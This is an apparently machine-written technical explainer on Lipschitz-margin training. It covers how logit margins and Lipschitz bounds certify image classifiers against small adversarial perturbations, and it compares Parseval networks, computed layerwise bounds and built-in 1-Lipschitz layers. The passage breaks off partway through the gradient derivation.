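# Lipschitz-margin training: adding a margin to the non-target logits to train certifiably robust classifiers

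## How a logit margin and a Lipschitz bound certify a prediction

Lipschitz-margin training is used for neural network classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. It makes it possible to prove, for a given input, that no small change to the input alters the predicted class. The name comes from Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama's *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The proof uses how far the highest class score is above the others and how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the gap is large and the scores change slowly, a small change to the input cannot change which class scores highest.

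The method defends against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too small to see, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier err. Such perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, so tests with random noise tend to miss them. Tests against known attacks are not much more reliable. Many defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018 proved inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

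A certificate avoids this arms race by proving, for one network and one input, that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the prediction, even if it comes from an attack nobody has invented yet. One way to get a certificate is exact verification, but this is NP-complete for common networks and takes too much computation for networks of useful size. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, which gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. The Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and, once the network's Lipschitz bound is known, requires only a single run of the network.

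### Logits, margins and distances

An image reaches the network as a vector x of numbers. The last layer returns one score per class, the logit, written z_i(x) for class i, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability softmax gives the target class y, the true label of the training example. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1. Softmax ranks the classes in the same order as their logits, so a certificate can be based on the logits alone.

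Every class other than y is a non-target class, and the runner-up class is the non-target class with the largest logit. The logit margin is the target's lead over the runner-up:

M(x) = z_y(x) − max_{i≠y} z_i(x)

The margin is positive exactly when the network classifies x correctly, ignoring ties. For a new input with no known label, the formula uses the predicted class in place of y.

The size of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean (l2) length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A perturbation of a given length can be concentrated in one pixel or spread thinly over the whole image, and a certificate has to cover both cases. A certified radius is a distance within which provably no perturbation can change the prediction.

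### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If L is at least that large for the map from inputs to logits, then for every x and every δ

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

If the Lipschitz constant L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the logit vector by at most 0.3. The Lipschitz condition applies to the logits, not the predicted class, which changes abruptly at the boundary between two classes.

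A network's exact Lipschitz constant generally can't be computed efficiently, so in practice L is a Lipschitz bound, a computed number meant to be at least as large as the constant. If L overestimates the constant, the proof still holds but the certificate is smaller, whereas an underestimate invalidates the proof. The usual bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of W.

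### The basic certificate and where √2 comes from

Tsuzuku and colleagues connect margin and bound in one proposition. Let δ be a perturbation of length r. If

M(x) ≥ √2 · L · r

then no non-target class can overtake y at x + δ.

To prove it, pick any non-target class i. Let a be the change in z_y between x and x + δ, and b the change in z_i. The whole vector of logits moves by at most Lr, and a and b are two of its coordinates, so

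a² + b² ≤ L²r²

The lead of y over i shrinks by b − a, which is at most |a| + |b|. Now (|a| + |b|)² = 2(a² + b²) − (|a| − |b|)², and dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side larger. Hence

|a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · r

The lead started at M(x) or more, so it cannot fall below zero. Since i was any non-target class, the proof is complete.

In the worst case, the target's logit falls by Lr/√2 while a rival's rises by the same amount. The combined change in the logits is at most Lr in l2 norm, and splitting it evenly between these two reduces the target's lead the most. Allowing each logit to move by the full Lr would give a looser bound and require a margin of 2Lr. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts from this looser kind of bound, adding one Lipschitz bound per logit, and then tightens it by bounding the difference between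 the two logits directly.

The factor depends on the norm used to measure distance. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give it as 2^(1−1/p) when the p-norm measures both inputs and logits. This is √2 for p = 2 and rises to 2 for the maximum norm, where each logit can move by the full amount the Lipschitz bound allows.

At exact equality the proof leaves room for a tie between y and a rival. Luo and colleagues therefore state the certificate with a strict inequality. The difference has no practical weight, since every perturbation shorter than r still leaves y strictly ahead. Solving for r gives the certified radius of a correctly classified input:

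R(x) = M(x) / (√2 · L)

R(x) is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The true distance may be much larger, because L bounds the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and the slope near x may be gentler.

### What the usual radii require

Researchers usually report results on small colour images at three radii: 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The denominator is 255 because colour values are usually stored as integers from 0 to 255, which are rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. For a network with L = 1, certification at these radii requires the following margins.

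| Test radius | Decimal | Margin needed when L = 1 | Budget spent on one colour value | Budget spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.20 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels each |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.40 | 72 levels | 1.3 levels each |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.60 | 108 levels | 1.9 levels each |

These perturbations are small relative to what a person would notice, and the margins look small too. Softmax confidence is a poor guide to certified robustness. With two classes, a margin of 0.20 gives the winner a softmax probability of only 55%, yet it is enough to certify the smallest radius when L = 1.

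### The pairwise certificate

The basic certificate charges every rival the same price, √2 · L. Some rivals deserve a lower one. Suppose the last layer computes z = W h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of all the layers below it, and let L_h be a Lipschitz bound for h. Write w_i for the row of W that belongs to class i. Then

z_y(x) − z_i(x) = (w_y − w_i) · h(x) + (b_y − b_i)

The constant at the end plays no part in how fast the difference changes. A step of length r in the input moves h by at most L_h · r, and so moves the difference by at most K_yi · r, where

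K_yi = ‖w_y − w_i‖ · L_h

This pairwise bound gives a certified radius equal to the smallest value of (z_y − z_i) / K_yi over all non-target classes i. Tsuzuku and colleagues state it as a second proposition and use it in their experiments. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses the same certificate for networks in which h is 1-Lipschitz (L_h ≤ 1). With this certificate, the rows of the last layer no longer have to be orthogonal.

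The pairwise certificate is never worse than the basic one, provided that the basic one uses L = ‖W‖ · L_h, which includes the last layer's norm. The difference w_y − w_i equals Wᵀv, where v has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The vector v has length √2, and Wᵀ stretches no vector by more than a factor of ‖W‖, so ‖w_y − w_i‖ ≤ √2 · ‖W‖ and K_yi ≤ √2 · L. The pairwise certificate therefore divides the lead over each rival class by a number no larger than the one the basic certificate uses.

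The pairwise rule can certify a substantially larger radius. For example, if L_h = 1 and two classes have rows of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, the distance between the rows is 1, so K_yi = 1. The norm of W is √1.5, and the basic certificate divides the margin by √2 · √1.5, or about 1.73. For the same margin, the pairwise rule therefore gives a radius 73% larger. If the rows are at right angles, the two certificates give the same radius.

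The class that limits the certified radius need not be the runner-up. If the runner-up's logit trails the predicted class's by 0.30 and K_yi = 1, the runner-up allows a radius of 0.30. A third class that trails by 0.40 with K_yi = 1.6 allows only 0.25, and the certificate must use the smaller radius.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Both certificates show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same label throughout a neighbourhood of that image, as Brau and colleagues point out. When the true label is unknown, certificates of this kind cannot be used to tell whether a prediction is right or wrong.

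Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is also called verified-robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA). It cannot rise as r grows. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 256 million parameters, trained without synthetic images, that classifies 85.0% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 73.2% at radius 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

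Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of examples that are both correct and robust, since a prediction may be robust even when the certificate is too loose to prove it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because any example the attack breaks is not robust. The gap between the two can be wide. Leino and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and reached 85.7% accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, its accuracy was 31.9% under a standard attack, and its certified accuracy was 0.0%.

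### Why an ordinary network earns no useful certificate

Ordinary training produces large margins, so small margins don't explain the zero. But a large margin alone doesn't guarantee robustness. For example, doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every logit, and therefore the margin, but it also doubles L and every K_yi, so the certified radius is unchanged.

Ordinary training can lower the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified examples by scaling up the logits, with no gain in robustness. For two classes, raising the margin from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out more generally that a loss can enlarge the logit margin without enlarging the margin in input space.

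Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on one image and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. No valid L for that network can be much below 100, because a smaller value would certify a radius within which the prediction is known to change. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Certification is hard partly because the network is steep and partly because the computed bound is usually far above the true Lipschitz constant. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) cites measurements on networks with unconstrained weights in which the product of the layers' constants exceeds the true constant by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. The bound for Leino and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was on the order of 10⁷. With L = 10⁷, certifying a radius of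 36/255 requires a margin of about two million.

Forcing L down can also reduce accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced a Lipschitz bound on a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, throughout training. With the bound below 10, a model of 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Language modelling differs from image classification, but in both tasks a network whose scores can change only slowly has less freedom to fit its data.

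Training for certificates therefore has to enlarge the margin relative to L without losing too much accuracy. Lipschitz-margin training builds this requirement into the loss, so it must compute a value of L at every training step.

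## Obtaining a Lipschitz bound: constrained layers or a bound computed at each step

A training loss that contains L needs a value for L while the weights are still changing. One method constrains the layers so that the network's Lipschitz constant stays near or below a number chosen in advance. The other leaves the weights free and computes a bound from their current values at every training step. Both methods bound the network's constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance can together stretch it by a factor of up to 1,024. If each layer has a constant of 1, the network cannot increase the distance.

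### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, constrained the layers. They started from the adversarial loss, which is the largest loss that a perturbation of length at most ε can cause on an example. Such a perturbation moves the logits by at most Lε. Cross-entropy, as a function of the logits, has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, because its gradient is the vector of softmax probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target's entry, and that vector is never longer than √2. Averaging over the data gives

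average adversarial loss ≤ average clean loss + √2 · L · ε

where the clean loss is the loss on unperturbed inputs. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the last term is 0.20. With a bound as large as an ordinary network's, the inequality says nothing useful.

To keep L small, Cisse and colleagues hold the constant of every hidden layer near 1 and leave the last layer to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. They push each hidden layer's weight matrix W towards orthonormal rows, meaning rows of length 1 at right angles to one another. All the singular values of such a matrix, which are its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, equal 1. Restoring this property exactly after every weight update would cost too much, so they follow each ordinary update with one small correction:

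W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The correction keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 fall and values between 0 and 1 rise. With β = 0.0003, the setting for the CIFAR datasets, one correction lowers a singular value of 1.5 only to 1.4994. If the ordinary updates didn't interfere, halving a small deviation from 1 would take about 1,150 corrections, or about three passes over the CIFAR-10 training images at a batch size of 128.

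The correction adds little computation for convolutions, which have small matrices, but more for large fully connected layers. For these layers, Cisse and colleagues correct only a random subset of rows at each step. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows corrected, so correcting 30% of them, which worked well in practice, takes about 9% as much.

Residual networks need a further change because their shortcuts add each block's input to its output. Adding two branches that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give a constant of 2, and this factor compounds from block to block. A Parseval network replaces the sum with a convex combination, a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The average has a constant of at most 1 if every branch does. The network learns the weights during training, and a projection after each step restores both constraints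 on them.

In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Parseval training kept the singular values close to 1, while ordinary training left them widely spread. Cisse and colleagues then attacked residual networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in a direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the best Parseval network kept 55.4% accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels, against 44.6% for an unconstrained network. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a network with orthonormal rows but ordinary sums scored 61.4%, below the unconstrained network's 67.2%, and using convex combinations instead of ordinary sums raised its score to 69.1%.

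Parseval networks use an ordinary cross-entropy loss, with no margin added to the logits and no target certified radius. The evidence for their robustness comes from a one-step attack, and a stronger attack could well have found more errors.

The constraint is also approximate. Brau and colleagues note that with β = 1/2 the correction is one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm, which turns a matrix into an orthogonal one. Four steps take a singular value from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999, so stopping early leaves the matrix only close to orthogonal. Methods that rely on this algorithm often run 3 steps in training and more (for example, 15) when the network is in use, according to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024). Parseval training takes one much smaller step per update. Singular values slightly above 1 can therefore remain, which would invalidate a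 certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

### Do the objections to Parseval networks hold?

Tsuzuku and colleagues objected that a small L does not by itself protect any prediction, because rescaling the logits changes L and the margins by the same factor.

The Parseval inequality is true, but a lower right-hand side need not mean more robustness. In a network with L = 10, a two-class example with a margin of 4 has a certified radius of 0.28 and a clean loss of 0.018, and the right-hand side is 2.01 for ε = 36/255. Dividing the logits by 10 leaves the certified radius unchanged and raises the clean loss to 0.51, but it lowers the right-hand side to 0.71. A network that always gives both classes the same logit is useless, yet its right-hand side is lower still, at 0.69.

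Their objection about batch normalization is also mathematically correct. This layer rescales each channel, which is one of the features that a layer computes at every image position. In a trained network, it multiplies channel i by γ_i / √(s_i² + ϵ), where γ_i is a learned factor, s_i² is a running average of the channel's variance and ϵ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If γ_i = 1 and the channel's standard deviation is 0.1, the factor is about 10. A convolution with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the batch normalization after it can then have a combined constant of about 10, so constraining the convolution alone does not control L.

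It is less clear whether this weakened the original Parseval networks. Cisse and colleagues say they used batch normalization in their unconstrained networks but do not mention it for the Parseval ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues state that the 2017 experiments used it, and they kept it in the Parseval networks they trained for their own comparison. In that comparison, Lipschitz-margin training was more robust to attack.

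The remaining objection looks weaker now than when Tsuzuku and colleagues made it. They argued that setting all singular values to 1 prevents a layer from discarding useless features, which an attacker can then exploit. Parseval networks do discard less. In the third layer of the fully connected network, capturing 99% of the variation in the activations took 82% of the available dimensions, against about 0.5% after ordinary training with weight decay. Cisse and colleagues saw this as better use of the network's capacity.

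However, the constraint does not entirely stop a network from discarding information. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must drop some directions even if its rows are orthonormal, and the last layer can discard any part of its input. Later results also favour orthogonality. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues note that several kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, even though they could shrink some directions.

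### Bounding each layer and combining the bounds

Tsuzuku and colleagues leave the weights unconstrained and compute L from them. They bound each component of the network and combine these bounds with three rules. Suppose f and g have bounds L₁ and L₂.

| Operation | Bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, f(g(x)) | L₁ · L₂ | f stretches what g has already stretched |
| Addition, f(x) + g(x) | L₁ + L₂ | The two changes may point the same way |
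| Concatenation, (f(x), g(x)) | √(L₁² + L₂²) | The two changes occupy separate coordinates |

Bias terms again have no effect on the Lipschitz constant. Among the common activation functions, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and tanh have a constant of 1, and the sigmoid has a constant of 1/4.

Pooling layers summarise small windows of an image by their maximum or average. Taking a maximum has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and averaging k values has a constant of 1/√k. If windows overlap so that each input value belongs to at most n of them, the layer's bound is √n times the bound for one window. With 3-by-3 windows that move two pixels at a time, a value belongs to at most four windows, so max-pooling has a bound of 2. Cisse and colleagues use a cruder count, the full window size n = 9, which gives a bound of 3.

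The same counting argument applies to convolutions. If the kernel, the small block of weights that slides over the image, is reshaped into a matrix W′, the convolution's spectral norm lies between ‖W′‖ and √n · ‖W′‖. For a 3-by-3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the upper bound can be three times too high. Over ten layers, the combined bound could be 59,049 times too high. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the norm of the convolution itself.

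### One step of power iteration per training step

Computing the exact spectral norm of every layer at every training step would be slow. Power iteration estimates the norm by scaling a vector u to length 1, replacing it with WᵀWu, and repeating. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so u soon points mostly along the direction that W stretches the most. After u is scaled to length 1 again, ‖Wu‖ approximates ‖W‖.

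The vector WᵀWu is the gradient of ½‖Wu‖² with respect to u, so deep-learning software can compute it automatically. The method therefore works for any linear layer, including a convolution, without anyone writing out the layer's matrix or its transpose.

Tsuzuku and colleagues run only one round per training step and carry u over to the next. The weights change little between steps, so u stays close to the right direction and the estimate improves as training proceeds. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) compares this with starting from a new random vector at each step. A random start saves memory but needs more rounds per step to perform comparably.

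Carrying u over can fail when a batch-normalization layer is handled on its own, because u can settle on a single channel and stay there even after another channel's factor has grown larger. Tsuzuku and colleagues prevent this by adding a small perturbation to u at every step.

Training with few rounds may also produce networks with looser bounds. Leino and colleagues found their bound fairly tight on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, looser on CIFAR-10, and looser still on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They had used fewer rounds on CIFAR-10 and fewer still on Tiny-ImageNet, and they suggest that more rounds might train networks with tighter bounds. This remains a conjecture because the datasets differ in many other ways. Power iteration also approaches the true norm from below, and an underestimate is tolerable during training but matters greatly once a certificate depends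 on it.

### Batch normalization and the cost of the method

In a trained network, batch normalization multiplies by a diagonal matrix D, so it can be merged with the preceding convolution W into a single linear layer, DW. Tsuzuku and colleagues run power iteration on the merged layer, which answers the objection about batch normalization and also gives a tighter bound. For example, if W multiplies two channels by 0.1 and 1, and D multiplies them by 10 and 1, bounding W and D separately gives 1 · 10 = 10, but the merged layer leaves both channels unchanged, so its norm is 1.

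During training, batch normalization uses the variance of the current batch, but the bound uses the factors that will apply after training. Tsuzuku and colleagues report that the bound regularized the network effectively despite this mismatch.

The vector u passes through a layer as if it were one more image in the batch, so with 128 images per batch it adds less than 1% to the computation. After training, L has to be computed only once for the whole network.

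Researchers still use computed bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies the same product of spectral norms and the same power iteration to networks that encode data for transmission. Its training loss includes a penalty that grows with the bound, so gradient descent lowers L directly.

### A three-layer example

As an example, a network has two inputs, two logits and three layers, with ReLU after the first and second. Each layer multiplies each coordinate by its own weight. If u starts with two equal entries in every layer and the weights stay fixed, one round of power iteration per training step gives these estimates.

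| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1 | |
| Estimate at step 1 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 2.25 |
| Estimate at step 2 | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 4.17 |
| Estimate at step 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 4.45 |
| Exact norm | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The bound is L = 4.5. For the input (1, 0.4), the three layers output (2, 0.4), (1, 0.6) and (1.5, 0.6) in turn. The margin is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9 / (√2 · 4.5) = 0.141, just enough to pass the test at radius 36/255. The pairwise certificate raises the radius to 0.166.

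The prediction is in fact much safer. The whole network multiplies each positive coordinate by 1.5, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.5 and the nearest point where the prediction changes is 0.424 away. The bound is three times too large because layer 1 stretches the first coordinate most, whereas layer 2 stretches the second most.

Other weights compute the same function. If layers 1 and 2 leave both coordinates unchanged and layer 3 multiplies both by 1.5, the logits are the same for every input, but the product of the norms is now 1.5. The certified radius rises to 0.424, the full distance to the boundary. Cross-entropy is identical for the two sets of weights, so ordinary training does not favor the second, but a loss that contains L is lower for it. Because the bound is differentiable, gradient descent can find weights that tighten it without making the predictions worse.

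### Residual blocks

The addition rule gives loose bounds for residual networks. A standard residual block computes r(x) = x + g(x), where g contains two or three layers with activations between them. If K_g is a bound for g, the rule gives 1 + K_g for the block. This is exact only when g stretches some direction by the full factor K_g without turning it, so that the lengths of the two terms add.

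Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that such alignment is unlikely, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. With K_g = 1, the rule gives a bound of 2. If x and g(x) were at right angles, the length would grow by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. Over 12 blocks, a factor of 2 compounds to 4,096 and a factor of √2 to 64. The rule also does not account for cancellation. If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every distance, but the rule gives a bound of 1.5.

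Their architecture, LiResNet, replaces g by a single convolution with no activation inside the block:

r(x) = x + Conv(x)

The block is now linear, and one convolution can express it. Adding 1 to the kernel's central weight for each channel's connection to itself has the same effect as adding x to the output. Power iteration on this combined kernel then estimates the norm of the block, including any cancellation, so the addition rule is no longer needed. The activations sit between blocks, so the network remains nonlinear.

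A LiResNet block is mathematically just a convolution, so its benefit over a plain convolutional network must come from training. The shortcut helps gradients pass through many layers. Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network at three depths with the same loss and measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutional | Standard residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
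| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The plain networks get worse with depth and eventually fail to train, even though they have no residual blocks that could loosen the bound. The standard residual networks train at every depth but do not improve with more layers. Only LiResNet improves with depth, though tripling the number of blocks adds about one percentage point. These results fit the view that a deep certified network needs both a shortcut and a tight bound.

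This approach needs few computing resources, so Hu and colleagues could train on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They reached 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, which they describe as the first deterministic result at that scale. Competing methods with orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit in memory at that image size.

Linear shortcuts do not make a global Lipschitz bound possible for standard transformers, because self-attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Self-attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and its output can change arbitrarily fast. Hu and colleagues tried modified attention layers that do have a finite constant and found that they certified less well than LiResNet.

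### Layers with a built-in constant of 1

Dividing a layer's weights by the layer's norm makes it 1-Lipschitz. Doing this after training does not improve certified robustness, because it shrinks the margins along with L, so the constraint has to apply during training. Newer methods build the constraint into the layer, so that a valid bound does not depend on a penalty or on an estimate that may not have converged.

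Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, let the optimizer change a free matrix P and use W = PD in the network. D is a diagonal matrix with entries

D_ii = (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2)

or zero if the sum is zero. To see why ‖PD‖ ≤ 1, take any v of length 1 and set w = Dv and M = PᵀP. Then ‖PDv‖² = Σ_ij M_ij w_i w_j. Since 2|w_i w_j| ≤ w_i² + w_j² and M is symmetric, this sum is at most Σ_i (Σ_j |M_ij|) w_i². The entries of D cancel the inner sums and leave at most Σ_i v_i² = 1.

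The layer, called AOL, puts no constraint on P and needs no iteration. But it shrinks some directions more than necessary unless the columns of P are orthogonal. For two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6, the singular values of PD are 1 and 0.5, whereas for orthogonal columns both are 1. This shrinking makes large margins harder to build, so training tends towards nearly orthogonal matrices without any explicit penalty. The rescaling also works for convolutions, where the computation it needs depends on the size of the kernel, not the image.

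The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, is exactly orthogonal. From a free matrix V with independent columns, it forms

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. This W is a reflection. It reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so it preserves length. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V would give W = −I whatever its entries. One such layer cannot express every orthogonal matrix, but in Lai and colleagues' experiments deep networks of them competed well with networks of other orthogonal layers.

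For convolutions, BRO uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a small matrix multiplication at each spatial frequency. Making each of these matrices orthogonal makes the convolution orthogonal. Earlier designs approximated orthogonal convolutions with a truncated series or an iterative solver, and the remaining error could push a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. Lai and colleagues found that one of these designs, LOT, lost orthogonality when they used a standard random initialization.

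In *LipNeXt*, the optimizer works directly on orthogonal weight matrices. Each update multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. That exponential is a rotation, so the product stays orthogonal. Because the updates are small, Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential by the first few terms of its series, stopping at the squared term when the norm of A is below 0.05. The truncation errors accumulate, so after every pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. No comparable update exists for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt mixes neighbouring image positions by shifting some channels sideways or up and down, which preserves length.

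### Cost, guarantee and freedom of architecture

| Approach | Extra work in training | Guarantee on L | Restrictions on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval networks | One correction per update | None that is strict, since singular values are only near 1 | Weighted averages replace sums, and batch normalization undoes the constraint |
| Computed layerwise bound | About one extra example per batch | Valid if the layer norms are accurate | Few, but standard residual blocks get loose bounds |
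| LiResNet | Power iteration on each block | Valid if the block norms are accurate | No activation inside a residual block |
| AOL | A closed-form rescaling | At most 1 at every step | Works for fully connected and convolutional layers |
| BRO | Fourier transforms and small matrix inversions | At most 1 at every step | Extra care for layers that change the number of channels |
| LipNeXt | At most five matrix multiplications per update, plus a reset to exact orthogonality once per pass | Restored to 1 at the end of each pass | Square matrices, and shifts in place of convolutions |

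Computed bounds allow the most freedom, because they work with any layer that has a differentiable bound, but they offer weaker guarantees. In one table, Prach and Lampert rate Lipschitz-margin training as offering no formal guarantee, and Leino and colleagues' method as offering one only if power iteration runs to convergence. Prach and Lampert's own AOL layer meets every criterion in the table, but they chose the criteria, which do not include accuracy.

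The difference in accuracy can be too small to decide between the two approaches. *LipNeXt* reprints results from Lai and colleagues for CIFAR-10 networks that differ in how they control the Lipschitz constant, all trained with additional synthetic images. At radius 36/255, the network with Lipschitz regularization had a certified accuracy of 78.1% and the BRO network 78.3%. At 108/255, they had 54.2% and 54.5%. On CIFAR-100, the regularized network was slightly behind at the smallest radius and slightly ahead at the largest.

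Training speed depends on the hardware as well as the amount of arithmetic. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass over ImageNet took 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million, and 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format. LiResNet with power iteration occasionally overflowed in that format and had to use 32-bit numbers, while BRO's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. Computed bounds take little computation for a given network, but they do not scale as well on hardware built for low precision.

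Brau and colleagues decline to rank the built-in constructions because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius. They refer readers to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023) for a systematic comparison.

Constrained layers affect the training loss mainly by making L a constant. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, then L = 1 throughout training, and the added margin √2 · c · L becomes the fixed offset √2 · c. Prach and Lampert, for example, use an offset of √2, which corresponds to a target radius of 1. The loss needs no estimate of L and passes no gradient through one. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss only by widening the logit margin, whereas with a computed bound it can also reduce L.

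## Adding the margin to the non-target logits

The basic certificate covers a correctly classified input at radius c when the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least √2 · c · L. Tsuzuku and colleagues build this condition into the training loss by adding √2 · c · L to every non-target logit. The loss is then low only if the target's logit is still the largest.

### One training step

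The user chooses the target radius c before training. For an image x with label y, one training step goes as follows.

1. Run the network on x to get the logits.
2. Compute L from the current weights.
3. Add m = √2 · c · L to every logit except z_y.
4. Apply softmax to the changed logits and take the cross-entropy loss for class y.
5. Backpropagate, which means computing the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and update the weights.

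In step 5, the weights affect the loss through both the logits and L, so the derivative has to include both effects. If the software treated m as a constant, gradient descent would still widen the margins, but the loss would not stop L from growing just as fast.

Backpropagation also computes the power iteration step. The derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's vector u is a positive multiple of WᵀWu, so Tsuzuku and colleagues store it as the new u.

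The margin is added only during training, and the trained network predicts from its unchanged logits. To stabilize training, Tsuzuku and colleagues scale m down on examples with small margins and raise c gradually over the first five passes through the data.

### The loss as a formula

Steps 3 and 4 give the loss

ℓ = −log [ exp(z_y) / (exp(z_y) + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i + m)) ]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z_y) gives

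ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i − z_y + m))

The loss depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting m from the target's logit makes each difference z_i − (z_y − m), which equals (z_i + m) − z_y, the difference after adding m to the non-target logits. The loss and all its derivatives are therefore the same in both cases. Recent work usually writes the loss with the subtraction. For example, *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) subtracts an offset from the target's logit and divides all the logits by a temperature.

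With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(m − M)), where M is the logit margin and m is the required margin. It depends only on the slack, M − m. A slack of −2 gives a loss of 2.13, a slack of 0 gives 0.69 and a slack of 2 gives 0.13. With more classes, each non-target class adds its own term, and the one with the highest logit adds the largest. Hinge losses, such as the one in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), also require a margin, but they are exactly zero once the target logit exceeds every other logit by that margin.

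### How the gradient divides its effort

Write q_i for the probability that softmax gives class i after the addition. Differentiating the loss gives

∂ℓ/∂z_i = q_i for each non-target class i

∂ℓ/∂z_y = −(1 − q_y)

∂ℓ/∂m = 1 − q_y

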